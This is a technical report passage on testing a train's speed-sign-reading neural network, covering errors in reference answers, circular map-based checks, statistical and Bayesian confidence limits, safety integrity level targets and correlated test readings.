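If the engineers observe disagreements in 0.8% of readings and know that a fraction $r$ = 0.5% of the reference answers are wrong, the network's error rate is $0.003/0.99$, or about 0.3%. In more than half of the recorded errors, the reference is wrong and the network is right. The result is very sensitive to $r$. If $r$ were 0.2%, the network's error rate would be 0.6%, and if $r$ were 0.8%, it would be zero. Once the network is about as reliable as the reference, the disagreements include errors from both, and recording more journeys will not separate the two.

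Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose the network is wrong in 0.6% of readings, the reference is wrong in 0.5%, and both are wrong in 0.25%. The network alone is then wrong in 0.35% and the reference alone in 0.25%, so the engineers see disagreements in 0.6%. The formula gives an error rate of 0.1%, a sixth of the true value. The correct expression is $e = d - r + 2b$, where $b$ is the share of readings in which both are wrong, but the engineers cannot obtain $b$ from the disagreements.

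The engineers should examine a random sample of passes as well as the recorded errors. If they investigate only the errors because there are few of them, they will remove false errors but leave false passes in place, which can only make the network look better. Reference answers from a survey are easier to check than labelled images, because measuring the 60 signs again checks the content of all 3,000 answers. Errors in position, timing and visibility can still differ from one journey to the next.

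### Circular checks

Suppose the train's computer calculates its position from the signs the network recognises. The train passes a "60" sign at kilometre 31.9, the network misreads it as "80", and the computer places the train at kilometre 31.4, where the survey lists an "80". The check passes because the misreading also produced the wrong position. In the formula, nearly every network error is now also a reference error, so disagreements can be rare even if the network is often wrong.

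Circularity can be less obvious than this. *A System-driven Automatic Ground Truth Generation Method* (2022) takes the correct driving corridor from a detailed map and shows how shifting the map to match a lane detector's output improves the fit. The shift may well correct an error in the car's position. But if engineers tested the same lane detector against the shifted map, an output 30 cm too far left would pull the map 30 cm left, and the test would not detect the error.

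The map that supplies the correct answers may itself come from a neural network. Ritika, Mittal and Rao (2017), in *Railway Track Specific Traffic Signal Selection Using Deep Learning*, detected signals in video from a locomotive to build a database of their locations. They report an overall accuracy of 94.7% on a 150 km route with 247 signals. If the remaining 5.3% were wrong or missing entries, about 13 signals would be affected. The test never checks for a signal that is missing from the database, so a similar network could overlook that signal on every journey without a recorded error. *Exploiting Sparse Semantic HD Maps for Self-Driving Vehicle Localization* (2019) describes a further step, in which cars build a map of traffic signs from their own image analysis and lidar, then use that map to find their position.

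Such maps are useful for driving and cheap to keep current. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) notes that fleets of connected vehicles are increasingly taking over map maintenance from specialised survey vehicles, although how many vehicles a reliable update requires is poorly understood. The value of these maps for testing depends on whether the map and the network under test are likely to make the same mistakes. Building the map with a different network is better than using the same one, but if both learned from similar images, both may overlook a sign half behind a tree. The same question applies to Gupta and Gao's protection levels, because they use a neural network to compare camera images with a lidar map.

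### Other sources of reference answers

A tester who needs reference answers for people and vehicles has to get them elsewhere. Hoss and colleagues review the main options.

| Source | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of fixed objects | One verified entry serves every journey | Leaves out everything that moves |
| Human labels on recorded images | Include people and vehicles | Slow, and limited to what the sensors recorded |
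| Second sensor set on the vehicle | Can reveal faults in the sensors under test | Much the same view, so the same objects are hidden |
| Satellite receivers on other road users | Accurate to a few centimetres in the open | Only for people and vehicles with the equipment |
| Drones or helicopters | Can see behind vehicles | Trees and bridges block the view, and alignment is difficult |

A second sensor set works best when the sensors under test are cheap. Automated cars often already carry the best available sensors, so there may be nothing better to use as the reference. Drones have a more useful viewpoint. *Griffin* (2025) illustrates this with pedestrians who are hidden from a car but visible from above. Moving objects make timing harder. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues combined sensors on cars and roadside poles, and estimate that an object moving at 50 km/h could be up to 0.7 m out of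 place within one combined lidar frame.

Human labels are often partly machine-made. For *Consensus Capture in Reference-Based UAV Video Stabilization* (2026), one annotator checked 4,245 rectangles around vehicles in drone video, redrew 1,345 of them and kept a detector's geometry for the other 2,900. The unrevised rectangles are about 5.8% wider across the vehicle than hand-drawn ones, so a score measured against them combines the reference's error with the tested method's error. As a cross-check, vehicle orientations from a second detector with a different design and different training data differed from the reference by a median of 0.82 degrees.

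Another idea is to let several sensor systems vote and count a system as wrong when most of the others disagree with it. This could cover very long distances without human work, but Hoss and colleagues found no published demonstration on real vehicles. The vote also fails when most of the systems make the same mistake. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) develops methods for using comparisons between systems to raise alarms during a journey. Voting and human labels both seem more useful as additions to the survey than as replacements, because they are usually less certain than the survey for fixed objects.

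### From image to steering

Some driving networks turn camera images directly into a steering angle or a speed without outputting any objects, so there is no speed-limit reading, such as "80", to compare with the survey. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes these from networks that also learn side tasks, such as detecting objects or estimating depth. Engineers can check the side outputs against the survey. However, a network could output "80" correctly and still drive at 100 km/h, because its steering and speed may not depend on that output.

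Testers look mainly at the driving commands. In the survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 80% of those who tested such networks examined speed control, 55% steering, 40% the planned path and 20% location tracking. About 65% used black-box tests, and nobody reported white-box tests.

A known position can still supply a limit for steering. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, simulated a car 2.164 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide, which leaves $(3.5 - 2.164)/2 = 0.668$ m on each side. At a speed $v$ and with a distance $L$ between the axles, a small constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ moves the car sideways by about

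$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

after $T$ seconds. They set $y$ to 0.668 m and chose $T$ from simulated drives. At 20 mph, the largest acceptable sustained error came to 1.2% of the car's maximum steering angle of 70 degrees, or 0.84 degrees. They then compared images from identical positions in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. Their method reads the network's parameters and covers all blends between a clear image and a degraded one. It revealed that a network could stay within the limit in both images and exceed it somewhere in between.

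A black-box tester on a real road cannot calculate that range or repeat a position exactly in different weather. The tester can measure the car's offset from the surveyed centreline and record an error if it exceeds 0.668 m. This is a valid check of the driving, but it reveals less about perception than checking a sign does. On a straight road, a network that always steers straight ahead will pass for some time. The car's offset also depends on its earlier steering, so successive measurements are closely related.

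Public evidence for these networks still consists mostly of benchmark scores, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Testers could get more specific evidence by placing signs themselves. If a car slows to 80 km/h at an "80" sign, it may be responding to the sign, to the traffic ahead or to a bend it learned in training. If testers replace the sign with a "60" on an empty road and the car then slows to 60, the sign is the likely cause.

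## How do passed checks become a probability of no error?

In the example, the network read 60 surveyed signs correctly on each of 50 journeys, which makes 3,000 correct readings. To calculate the probability of an error on the next journey, engineers start with the simplest model of these readings, which assumes that each has the same unknown probability $p$ of being wrong and that they are independent. Neither assumption holds exactly, because a dirty lens can spoil several readings in a row and a test in June includes no snow, but more realistic calculations build on this model.

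### From 3,000 passes to a limit

If the network misreads a sign with probability $p$, it reads $n$ independent signs without error with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 3,000 signs, this probability is about $10^{-13}$ at an error rate of 1%, 5% at 0.1%, and 74% at 0.01%. The error-free record therefore nearly rules out an error rate of 1%, is evidence against 0.1%, and is consistent with 0.01%.

Engineers put the 95% limit $p_u$ at the point where an error-free record would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

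$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 3{,}000$ the limit is 0.0998%, or about one error in 1,000 readings. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so $p_u \approx 3/n$. Halving the limit takes twice as many readings. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the limit is about $4.6/n$.

If $p$ is no larger than $p_u$, the next $m$ readings are all right with a probability of at least

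$$(1-p_u)^m = 0.05^{m/n}.$$

For the 60 signs of the next journey this is $0.05^{60/3000}$, or 94.2%. The number of signs cancels out because $60/3000$ is one journey in 50. A line with 600 signs and 50 error-free journeys would also give 94.2%, because the limit per sign would be ten times lower but each journey would have ten times as many signs. The guaranteed probability falls quickly over longer periods, to 54.9% for the next ten journeys together and 5% for the next 50.

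### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit, not the probability that this particular limit is correct. That probability depends on which networks engineers test. Suppose every network in one workshop misreads one sign in 500. About two or three in 1,000 of these networks would get through 3,000 readings without an error, and the limit of 0.0998% would be wrong for each of them. In a workshop that produces only nearly perfect networks, the same error-free test record would give a correct limit every time.

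In the example, we can say with 95% confidence that the next journey has at least a 94.2% probability of being free of error. Some safety targets require a single percentage instead of two. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) get a single number for a toy classifier by adding the probability that their confidence limits are wrong to the error probability. For the signs, this method gives a chance of an error on the next journey of up to 5.8% plus 5%, or 10.8%. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that the method treats confidence as a Bayesian probability, which requires a suitable assumption about $p$ before the test.

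### One error, and then a repair

If the network misreads one of the 3,000 signs, the limit moves to the value of $p$ at which *at most one* error would have had a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05.$$

The solution is about $4.74/n$, or 0.158% here, so the next journey has at least a 90.9% probability of being free of error. With two errors, the limit is about $6.30/n$.

Engineers who believe that the error was bad luck could leave the network unchanged and continue testing. After about 29 more error-free journeys, the limit is back at 0.0998%. However, if they extend the test only because they saw an error, they weaken the guarantee. A network whose true error rate is exactly 0.0998% has a 5% chance of passing the original test. It has another 2.6% chance of making one error and then completing the extension without a second. It therefore passes 7.6% of the time, which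 lowers the confidence from 95% to about 92%. Engineers can avoid this by setting the rule for extensions before they start and calculating the confidence for the whole plan.

More often they will repair the network, for instance by training it further with pictures of the misread sign. The training changes parameters that the network also uses for other signs, so it may now get the old sign right and a different one wrong. In effect, they have a new network with its own value of $p$, and the 3,000 readings were made by the old one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument about ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and they saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. A programmer can at least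 read the changed lines of an ordinary program, but a retrained network can't be checked that way.

Running the repaired network on the stored images from the old test is still worthwhile, because it reveals signs that the old network read correctly and the repaired one misreads. But once engineers have used those images to train the network or to choose between versions, a pass on them no longer counts as a fresh reading.

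A developer who restarts the count after every repair can still pass by luck. Suppose the repairs make no difference, so each version has an error rate of 0.0998% and a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one that passed.

Reliability growth models are meant to avoid restarting the testing with each new version. They fit a trend to the failures of successive versions and extrapolate it to the latest one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), fitted such a trend to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the program to one failure in $10^9$ flights of ten hours, but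 finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report the same slowdown in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. The faults that show up most often are removed first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less.

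*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies eight growth models to 51 months of data from the driverless car company Waymo, in which control passed from the car to a human 528 times. The models were useful for forecasting these handovers, and the best estimate of the median distance to the next one was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Zhao and colleagues reject the models for safety decisions because the latest change to the car could have made it much worse, and the models would keep extrapolating the old trend until the next failure.

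### Averaging over possible error rates

A Bayesian calculation gives a single probability for the next journey, but it needs a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each value of $p$ is before the test. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the system's own failure probability (aleatory), which is generally unknown, from the assessor's probability (epistemic), which reflects what the assessor can know from the evidence.

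The simplest prior is uniform, with equal weight on every value of $p$ from 0 to 1. After $n$ passes, the assessor multiplies the weight of each value by $(1-p)^n$, the probability of those passes. The probability that the next $m$ readings are also right is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

For the next journey this is $3001/3061$, or 98.0%.

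| Further journeys, all without error | Lower limit, at 95% confidence | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 83.3% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 33.3% |

The Bayesian numbers are higher because engineers average over all values of $p$ to get the 98.0%, whereas they assume that $p$ is at the 95% limit to get the 94.2%. After the test, most of the weight is well below that limit, and the average error rate is 0.033%, a third of the limit. The higher numbers don't come from an optimistic prior, since the uniform prior has an average error rate of 50% and gives only a 0.1% chance to rates below one in 1,000. It also leads to nearly the same 95% limit as the classical method, as Zhao and colleagues found when the two curves in their comparison coincided almost exactly.

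The result still depends heavily on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 99.0% for the next journey. An assessor who puts half the weight on $p$ being exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly gets more than 99.999% from the same 3,000 readings. That belief might be reasonable for a very simple program, but it is hard to defend for a perception network, since engineers expect that some image will produce an error.

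Littlewood and Strigini work in hours of operation and use a family of priors with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without failure is

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

With $a = 1$, the parameter $b$ counts as extra hours of error-free testing that the assessor assumes before the test. Complete ignorance corresponds to $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which gives the system a 50:50 chance of running without error for as long again as it already has. They also consider an assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a further million error-free hours. With $a = 1$, this takes $b = 999{,}000$, so the assessor must have already believed in even odds of 999,000 error-free hours before the test, which contributed only a thousandth of the million.

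### Working from a few stated beliefs

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, with a weight for every possible error rate, but they may be able to justify one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the network misreads at most one sign in 10,000". Many priors are consistent with this statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for exactly the quantity needed here, the probability that the next $m$ demands all go well. With a confidence of $\theta$ that $p$ is at most $\epsilon$, and $n$ passes without an error, it is the smallest value of

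$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^{n+m} + (1-\theta)(1-x)^{n+m}}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^{n} + (1-\theta)(1-x)^{n}}$$

for any $x$ above $\epsilon$. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly one error in 10,000, the highest rate that the belief allows, and the other 10% at a single higher rate $x$. If $x$ were very high, the network could hardly have passed 3,000 checks, and if it were only just above one in 10,000, it would do little harm. For the signs, the most damaging value is about 4.4 errors in 10,000, and the next journey is then free of error with a probability of 99.3%. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the result is 97.3%. An assessor with no beliefs at all gets a worst case of zero, however many checks the network has passed, because the whole weight can then lie as close to $p = 1$ as one likes.

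So the 98.0% from the uniform prior is not cautious, even though a uniform prior seems like a weak assumption. Salako and Muhammad also stress that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim being assessed. The worst prior for a claim about the next journey can differ from the worst prior for a claim about $p$ itself, so an assessor cannot use one "safe" prior for every claim.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to road testing, where the claim is that an automated car causes no more fatalities per mile than human drivers. The American rate for human drivers in 2013 was $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. They assume that developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and, before any road test, have confidence $\theta$ that they have succeeded. With $\theta = 0.9$, the odds of success start at 9 to 1. A final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to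 multiply the odds by only 2.1. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where fatality-free miles are the weakest evidence against it, and even then 69 million miles are enough. With $\theta = 0.1$, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the test has to multiply them by 171.

The same formula works for signs. The last column of the table uses a goal of one error in 10,000 readings and a claim of at most one error in 1,000.

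| Method, for 95% confidence | Miles without a fatality | Sign readings without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 2,995 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 830 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 5,710 |

The method needs fewer miles than the classical one only if the prior confidence is above roughly 50%. The first assessor saves 206 million miles entirely because of the 90% prior confidence, so that confidence needs evidence as good as the miles it replaces. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means, but they say that justifying beliefs strong enough for the targets people want is an unsolved problem. No amount of testing can support a claim better than the goal itself, because the prior belief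 is consistent with a car that only just meets the goal, and the method uses the worst prior consistent with that belief.

After a fatality, the conservative method becomes much stricter than the others. To claim a rate of $4.12 \times 10^{-9}$ per mile after one fatality, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles and the conservative method 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. With 43 fatalities and a claim of $8.72 \times 10^{-9}$, they require 6.4 billion and 78.9 billion miles. The difference comes from a third stated belief, that no car can be better than $10^{-15}$ per mile because of events such as a tyre failing on a motorway. This floor has no effect when there are no fatalities. With even one, the worst prior places the 90% at the floor instead of at the goal. A car that safe would almost never have had a fatality, so the fatality is strong evidence against the car being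 that good. With a floor of $10^{-12}$, the same formula gives 2.2 billion miles for one fatality instead of 3.88 billion, so an assessor has to defend the floor as carefully as the 90%.

Later work extends the method to records that don't quite match the system or conditions being assessed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how to carry over part of a vehicle's record from one driving area to another that has fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, the conservative confidence is 0.844 without any evidence from the old area, and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from it. More scenarios from the old area add almost nothing, because the stated beliefs limit how high the confidence can go. An assessor could treat a repaired network similarly, given reason to think the repair did no harm.

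Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study records that give the number of errors but not their type. In their invented example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, two missed interventions and two unnecessary ones. They find that an assessor using a log without this distinction can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use it cautiously. For each error, a railway should therefore record whether the network read "60" as "80" or "80" as "60".

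All of these versions depend on how closely the readings resemble independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022) conclude in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor with weak prior evidence may even have to become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate.

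### Three hundred million hours

Safety standards grade functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, level 4 requires fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have a dangerous failure every 20 years on average.

The rule of $3/n$ applies to hours as well as readings, so a demonstration at 95% confidence takes about $3 \times 10^8$ hours without a dangerous failure. Braband and Schäbe give the same number for accepting a level 4 system as "proven in use", and remark that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice. The fleet of 1,000 trains runs 5 million hours a year, so it would need 60 years with the network unchanged throughout. A single dangerous failure would raise that to 95 years. Braband and Schäbe add that the algorithm can have only part of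 the permitted failure rate, since the hardware fails too. If the network is allowed half of that rate, the 60 years become 120.

At 100 km/h, the example's 50 journeys take 60 hours, so the limit is $3/60$, or 0.05 errors per hour, which is five million times the level 4 rate. More signs along the line would not lower this limit, because twice as many signs would give twice as many readings per hour, and each reading would have to be twice as reliable to keep the hourly rate the same.

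For level 4, the standard also sets an easier target that someone might use by mistake, a limit of 0.0001 *per demand*. A run of 30,000 error-free readings, or 500 journeys, would support that limit. A per-demand limit suits what Littlewood and Strigini call a safety system, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, which acts only when another system has got into a dangerous state. A network that reads 50 signs an hour and is wrong once in 10,000 readings makes an error every 200 hours on average.

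Lower levels are also hard to reach. Shubinsky and colleagues expect driverless trains to need level 2, which they define as $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, and calculate that showing this with 90% confidence takes $3 \times 10^6$ to $3 \times 10^7$ failure-free hours. Their factor of 3 corresponds to 95% confidence; the factor for 90% is 2.3. A single system running day and night would need more than 300 years for the smaller number. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, could accumulate those hours in six years, which is conceivable if the network stays the same for that long.

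The basic argument dates from two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, concerned mainly with aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of less than $10^{-9}$ failures per hour prompted their paper. The 1993 paper also mentions a processor for urban trains with a requirement of $10^{-12}$. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in $10^9$. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before failing, and with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. They show that an assessor without prior beliefs who wants even odds that a system will run for another $10^9$ hours without failure must first observe $10^9$ failure-free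 hours.

Butler and Finelli did find that engineers could test one kind of system this far, one that receives few inputs in service but can process them quickly in the laboratory. Sign reading would qualify if engineers already had enough recorded encounters. At 50 signs an hour, Level 4 allows one dangerous error in 5 billion readings, so demonstrating it takes about 15 billion error-free readings. If a computer needs a second for each stored encounter, 1,000 computers would finish in less than six months. But recording 15 billion separate encounters at 50 an hour would take the same $3 \times 10^8$ hours on the track. The survey supplies correct answers cheaply but does not shorten this time.

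### Ways round the waiting time

A train could use two networks and stop when they disagree. If each is wrong once in 10,000 readings and their errors are independent, both are wrong together once in $10^8$ readings. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can assume this independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program received a million inputs each, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks trained on similar pictures seem at least as likely to share mistakes as two programmers. Testing a particular pair for joint errors takes about as long as testing one very reliable system.

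A later reply, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), argues that certifying a new aircraft type requires only enough evidence to cover the first six months of a small fleet, rather than the type's whole working life. If the fleet operates without failure in those months, that record supports the next six months with a larger fleet. Part of the initial confidence comes from a probability that the software contains no faults, in which case it will never fail however long it runs.

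A perception network lacks that second ingredient, so a high chance of passing each step does not make passing all of them likely. Under Littlewood and Strigini's ignorance prior, a fleet that extends its total experience by 1% at a time has a 99% chance of completing each step without an error. Growing from 60 hours to $3 \times 10^8$ hours takes about 1,550 such steps, and the chance of completing all of them without an error is $60/(3 \times 10^8)$, or one in five million. Cautious growth is still worthwhile because it limits how many trains are exposed when the first error occurs, but it cannot make a level 4 demonstration likely to succeed.

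The approach that seems most promising doesn't require proving everything about the complex part. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design with two channels, one complex and the other so simple that it may well contain no faults, which lets an assessor reach high confidence with simple arithmetic. If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor sees a 1% chance that the simple one has any fault, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most $0.0001 \times 0.01$, or one in a million. This bound holds even if a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does, so the objection to the two networks doesn't apply. Braband and Schäbe recommend a similar design for AI in general, in which a simple conventional system checks the dangerous decisions and blocks them. For speed signs, the simple channel could be a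 stored list of limits for each stretch of track. No such list exists for people on the track, so the simple channel would have to detect them some other way.

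## How many independent tests does a moving platform collect?

Errors in the 3,000 readings from the example line can come in groups, although this report has so far counted the readings as independent tests. The train's camera records many frames of each sign, the train passes the same 60 signs on every journey, and all the readings from one journey come through the same lens in much the same weather. If the record is error-free, this grouping doesn't weaken a claim about the next journey on the same line, provided the journeys are independent of each other, but it greatly weakens a claim about a new line.

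*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* lists several causes of such grouping. One is the *failure region*, a set of similar inputs that all lead to an error. A vehicle's surroundings change gradually, so once its inputs enter such a region, they tend to stay there. A low sun behind the signs, for example, may last for half the journey. An error can also corrupt the software's stored state and make the next error more likely, for example when a tracking program remembers a wrong "60". Conditions can also steadily worsen, as when a storm builds.

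### Frames of one approach

The 3,000 encounters produce 540,000 frames, at about 180 frames per approach. If no frame contains an error and the engineers count each one as a test, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/540,000, or one error in 180,000. Successive frames are nearly identical, so quoting this limit as the error rate per sign overstates the evidence by a factor of 180.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, measured how strongly a network's errors depend on each other across images taken while approaching the same traffic sign. They used a German collection of 1,307 such image series, each with 29 or 30 images, and added artificial rain, darkness, haze, dirt on the lens and other defects. They then tested the network on sequences of ten images. It misread 7.89% of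 the single images. When its ten answers for a sequence were combined by vote, the result was wrong in 3.69% of cases. This was more than 60 times the rate expected if the errors had been independent, which was less than 0.06%.

Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the error probabilities of successive images, which is correct only for independent errors and made the estimates far too confident. They attribute this to conditions that stay constant or change slowly during an approach. Some of the dependence between errors came from their experiment, which kept the weather setting fixed throughout each approach and varied only motion blur and artificial backlight. That is realistic for a few seconds of driving, but the factor of 60 may not hold for a railway.

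Their remedy is a separate model that estimates the chance of error partly from how many of the images agree. For 65.9% of the cases, it gives an error probability of 0.72%, with a stated confidence of 99.9%. The images used to calibrate it show only 392 real approaches, each in 28 artificial settings. The 99.9% confidence can therefore be trusted only if the calculation doesn't count the 28 versions of an approach as separate tests.

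Whether successive frames are independent can also depend on what causes the error. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated cars, considers a car that misplaces an oncoming vehicle in several frames, misjudges its speed and makes a dangerous left turn. The paper treats the misplacements as independent if rain causes them, but if the other car's reflective surface causes them, they recur in every frame. The distinction is useful, but the rain example seems optimistic, since a drop that settles on the lens also stays there from frame to frame. Counting each approach as one reading, as in the example, avoids having to decide whether its frames are independent.

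### The next journey on the same line

For a claim about the next journey, the engineers can treat each whole journey as one trial. It succeeds if all 60 readings are right and fails if at least one is wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that a journey contains an error. After 50 error-free journeys, the 95% limit $q_u$ follows from

$$(1-q_u)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-q_u = 0.05^{1/50} = 94.2\%.$$

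The calculation with 3,000 readings gave the same number, and it always will. With $m$ signs and $J$ journeys there are $mJ$ readings, and the limit $p_u$ on the error rate per reading satisfies $(1-p_u)^{mJ} = 0.05$. Taking the $J$-th root of both sides gives

$$(1-p_u)^m = 0.05^{1/J}.$$

The left side is the probability that $m$ independent readings are all correct, and the right side is the result for $J$ whole journeys. The result for journeys does not depend on any assumption about what happens within a journey. The 94.2% would still hold if a dirty lens spoiled all 60 readings together, or if one difficult sign caused every error on the line.

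The repeated visits are not a problem here because the claim is about the same signs that were tested. If the sign at kilometre 31.4 is hard to read, it was hard on all 50 test journeys and will be hard on the next one, so the test results already reflect that difficulty.

The two calculations give different results once errors occur. Suppose the lens gets dirty on one journey and the network misreads 20 signs, while the other 49 journeys are error-free. If the engineers treat these as 20 independent errors in 3,000 readings, they can claim only a probability of about 56% that the next journey will be error-free. If they count one failed journey in 50, they can claim 90.9%. Assuming independence can therefore be pessimistic for a claim about whole journeys, because errors that all fall on the same journey spoil only that one.

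The engineers still have to assume that the journeys are independent and equally likely to contain an error. This assumption is easy to violate. If the train ran five journeys a day for ten days, and light and weather hardly changed during a day, the five journeys of one day may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the fifty journeys count as only ten trials, and the 94.2% falls to $0.05^{1/10}$, or 74.1%. A lens left uncleaned for a week has the same effect. Zhao and colleagues make a similar assumption for driverless cars, with a constant and independent failure probability for every mile. They acknowledge that changing road conditions may violate it, but consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases.

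Engineers can make the independence assumption more plausible by spreading the journeys out. Fifty journeys on 50 days across a year, with normal cleaning in between, are much closer to independent trials than 50 journeys in ten days in June, and they need no more track time.

### A new line with 60 unseen signs

Now suppose the network has to work on another line with 60 new signs. The 50 test journeys sampled 50 sets of conditions but only 60 signs, and a sign that was easy on the first journey was probably easy on the other 49 too. The engineers now want to draw conclusions from one set of signs about another, so the signs are the units that matter. They also have to assume that both sets are like random samples of all the railway's signs.

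Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each village, since neighbours tend to resemble each other. They measure the resemblance with a correlation $r$, which is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Here, a group consists of the $k$ visits to one sign. If a single reading has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $k$ independent readings has variance $k\sigma^2$. With correlation, each of the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of readings adds another $r\sigma^2$. The variance therefore grows by the factor

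$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k\sigma^2} = 1 + (k-1)r.$$

This factor is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of readings by it gives the *effective sample size*. In a worked example from PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a survey of 250 people from several sites has a design effect of 5.56, so it provides as much information as a survey of 44 unrelated people.

If $r$ is 0.3 for the signs, 50 visits to each give a design effect of $1 + 49 \times 0.3 = 15.7$, and the 3,000 readings count as about 191 independent readings. Putting 191 into the formula for an error-free record raises the limit on the error rate from 0.1% to 1.6%. The probability that the network reads all 60 new signs correctly is then at least $0.05^{60/191}$, or about 39%.

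| Correlation $r$ | Readings count as | Limit on error rate | No error at 60 new signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 94.2% |
| 0.01 | 2,013 | 0.15% | 91.5% |
| 0.05 | 870 | 0.34% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 191 | 1.6% | 39% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% | 5% |

At $r = 1$, the network reads each sign either always correctly or always wrongly, so the engineers would have learned as much from one visit to each sign as from 50. They have only 60 independent tests, which support almost no conclusions about another 60 signs.

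Even a small $r$ matters when the groups are large. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* mentions an Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea with groups of about 80 people and an $r$ of about 0.05. The formula gives a design effect of nearly 5 (the paper gives about 4), so the trial needed several times as many cases as a trial of unrelated people would have.

More journeys soon add little. As $k$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of signs divided by $r$, which is $60/0.3 = 200$ here. The first ten journeys count as 162 independent readings, the next 40 add only 29, and a thousand more would add fewer than ten. If the engineers instead surveyed another 60 signs and passed each 50 times, the total would double to 382. A claim about new lines is therefore better tested on many lines a few times each than on one line many times.

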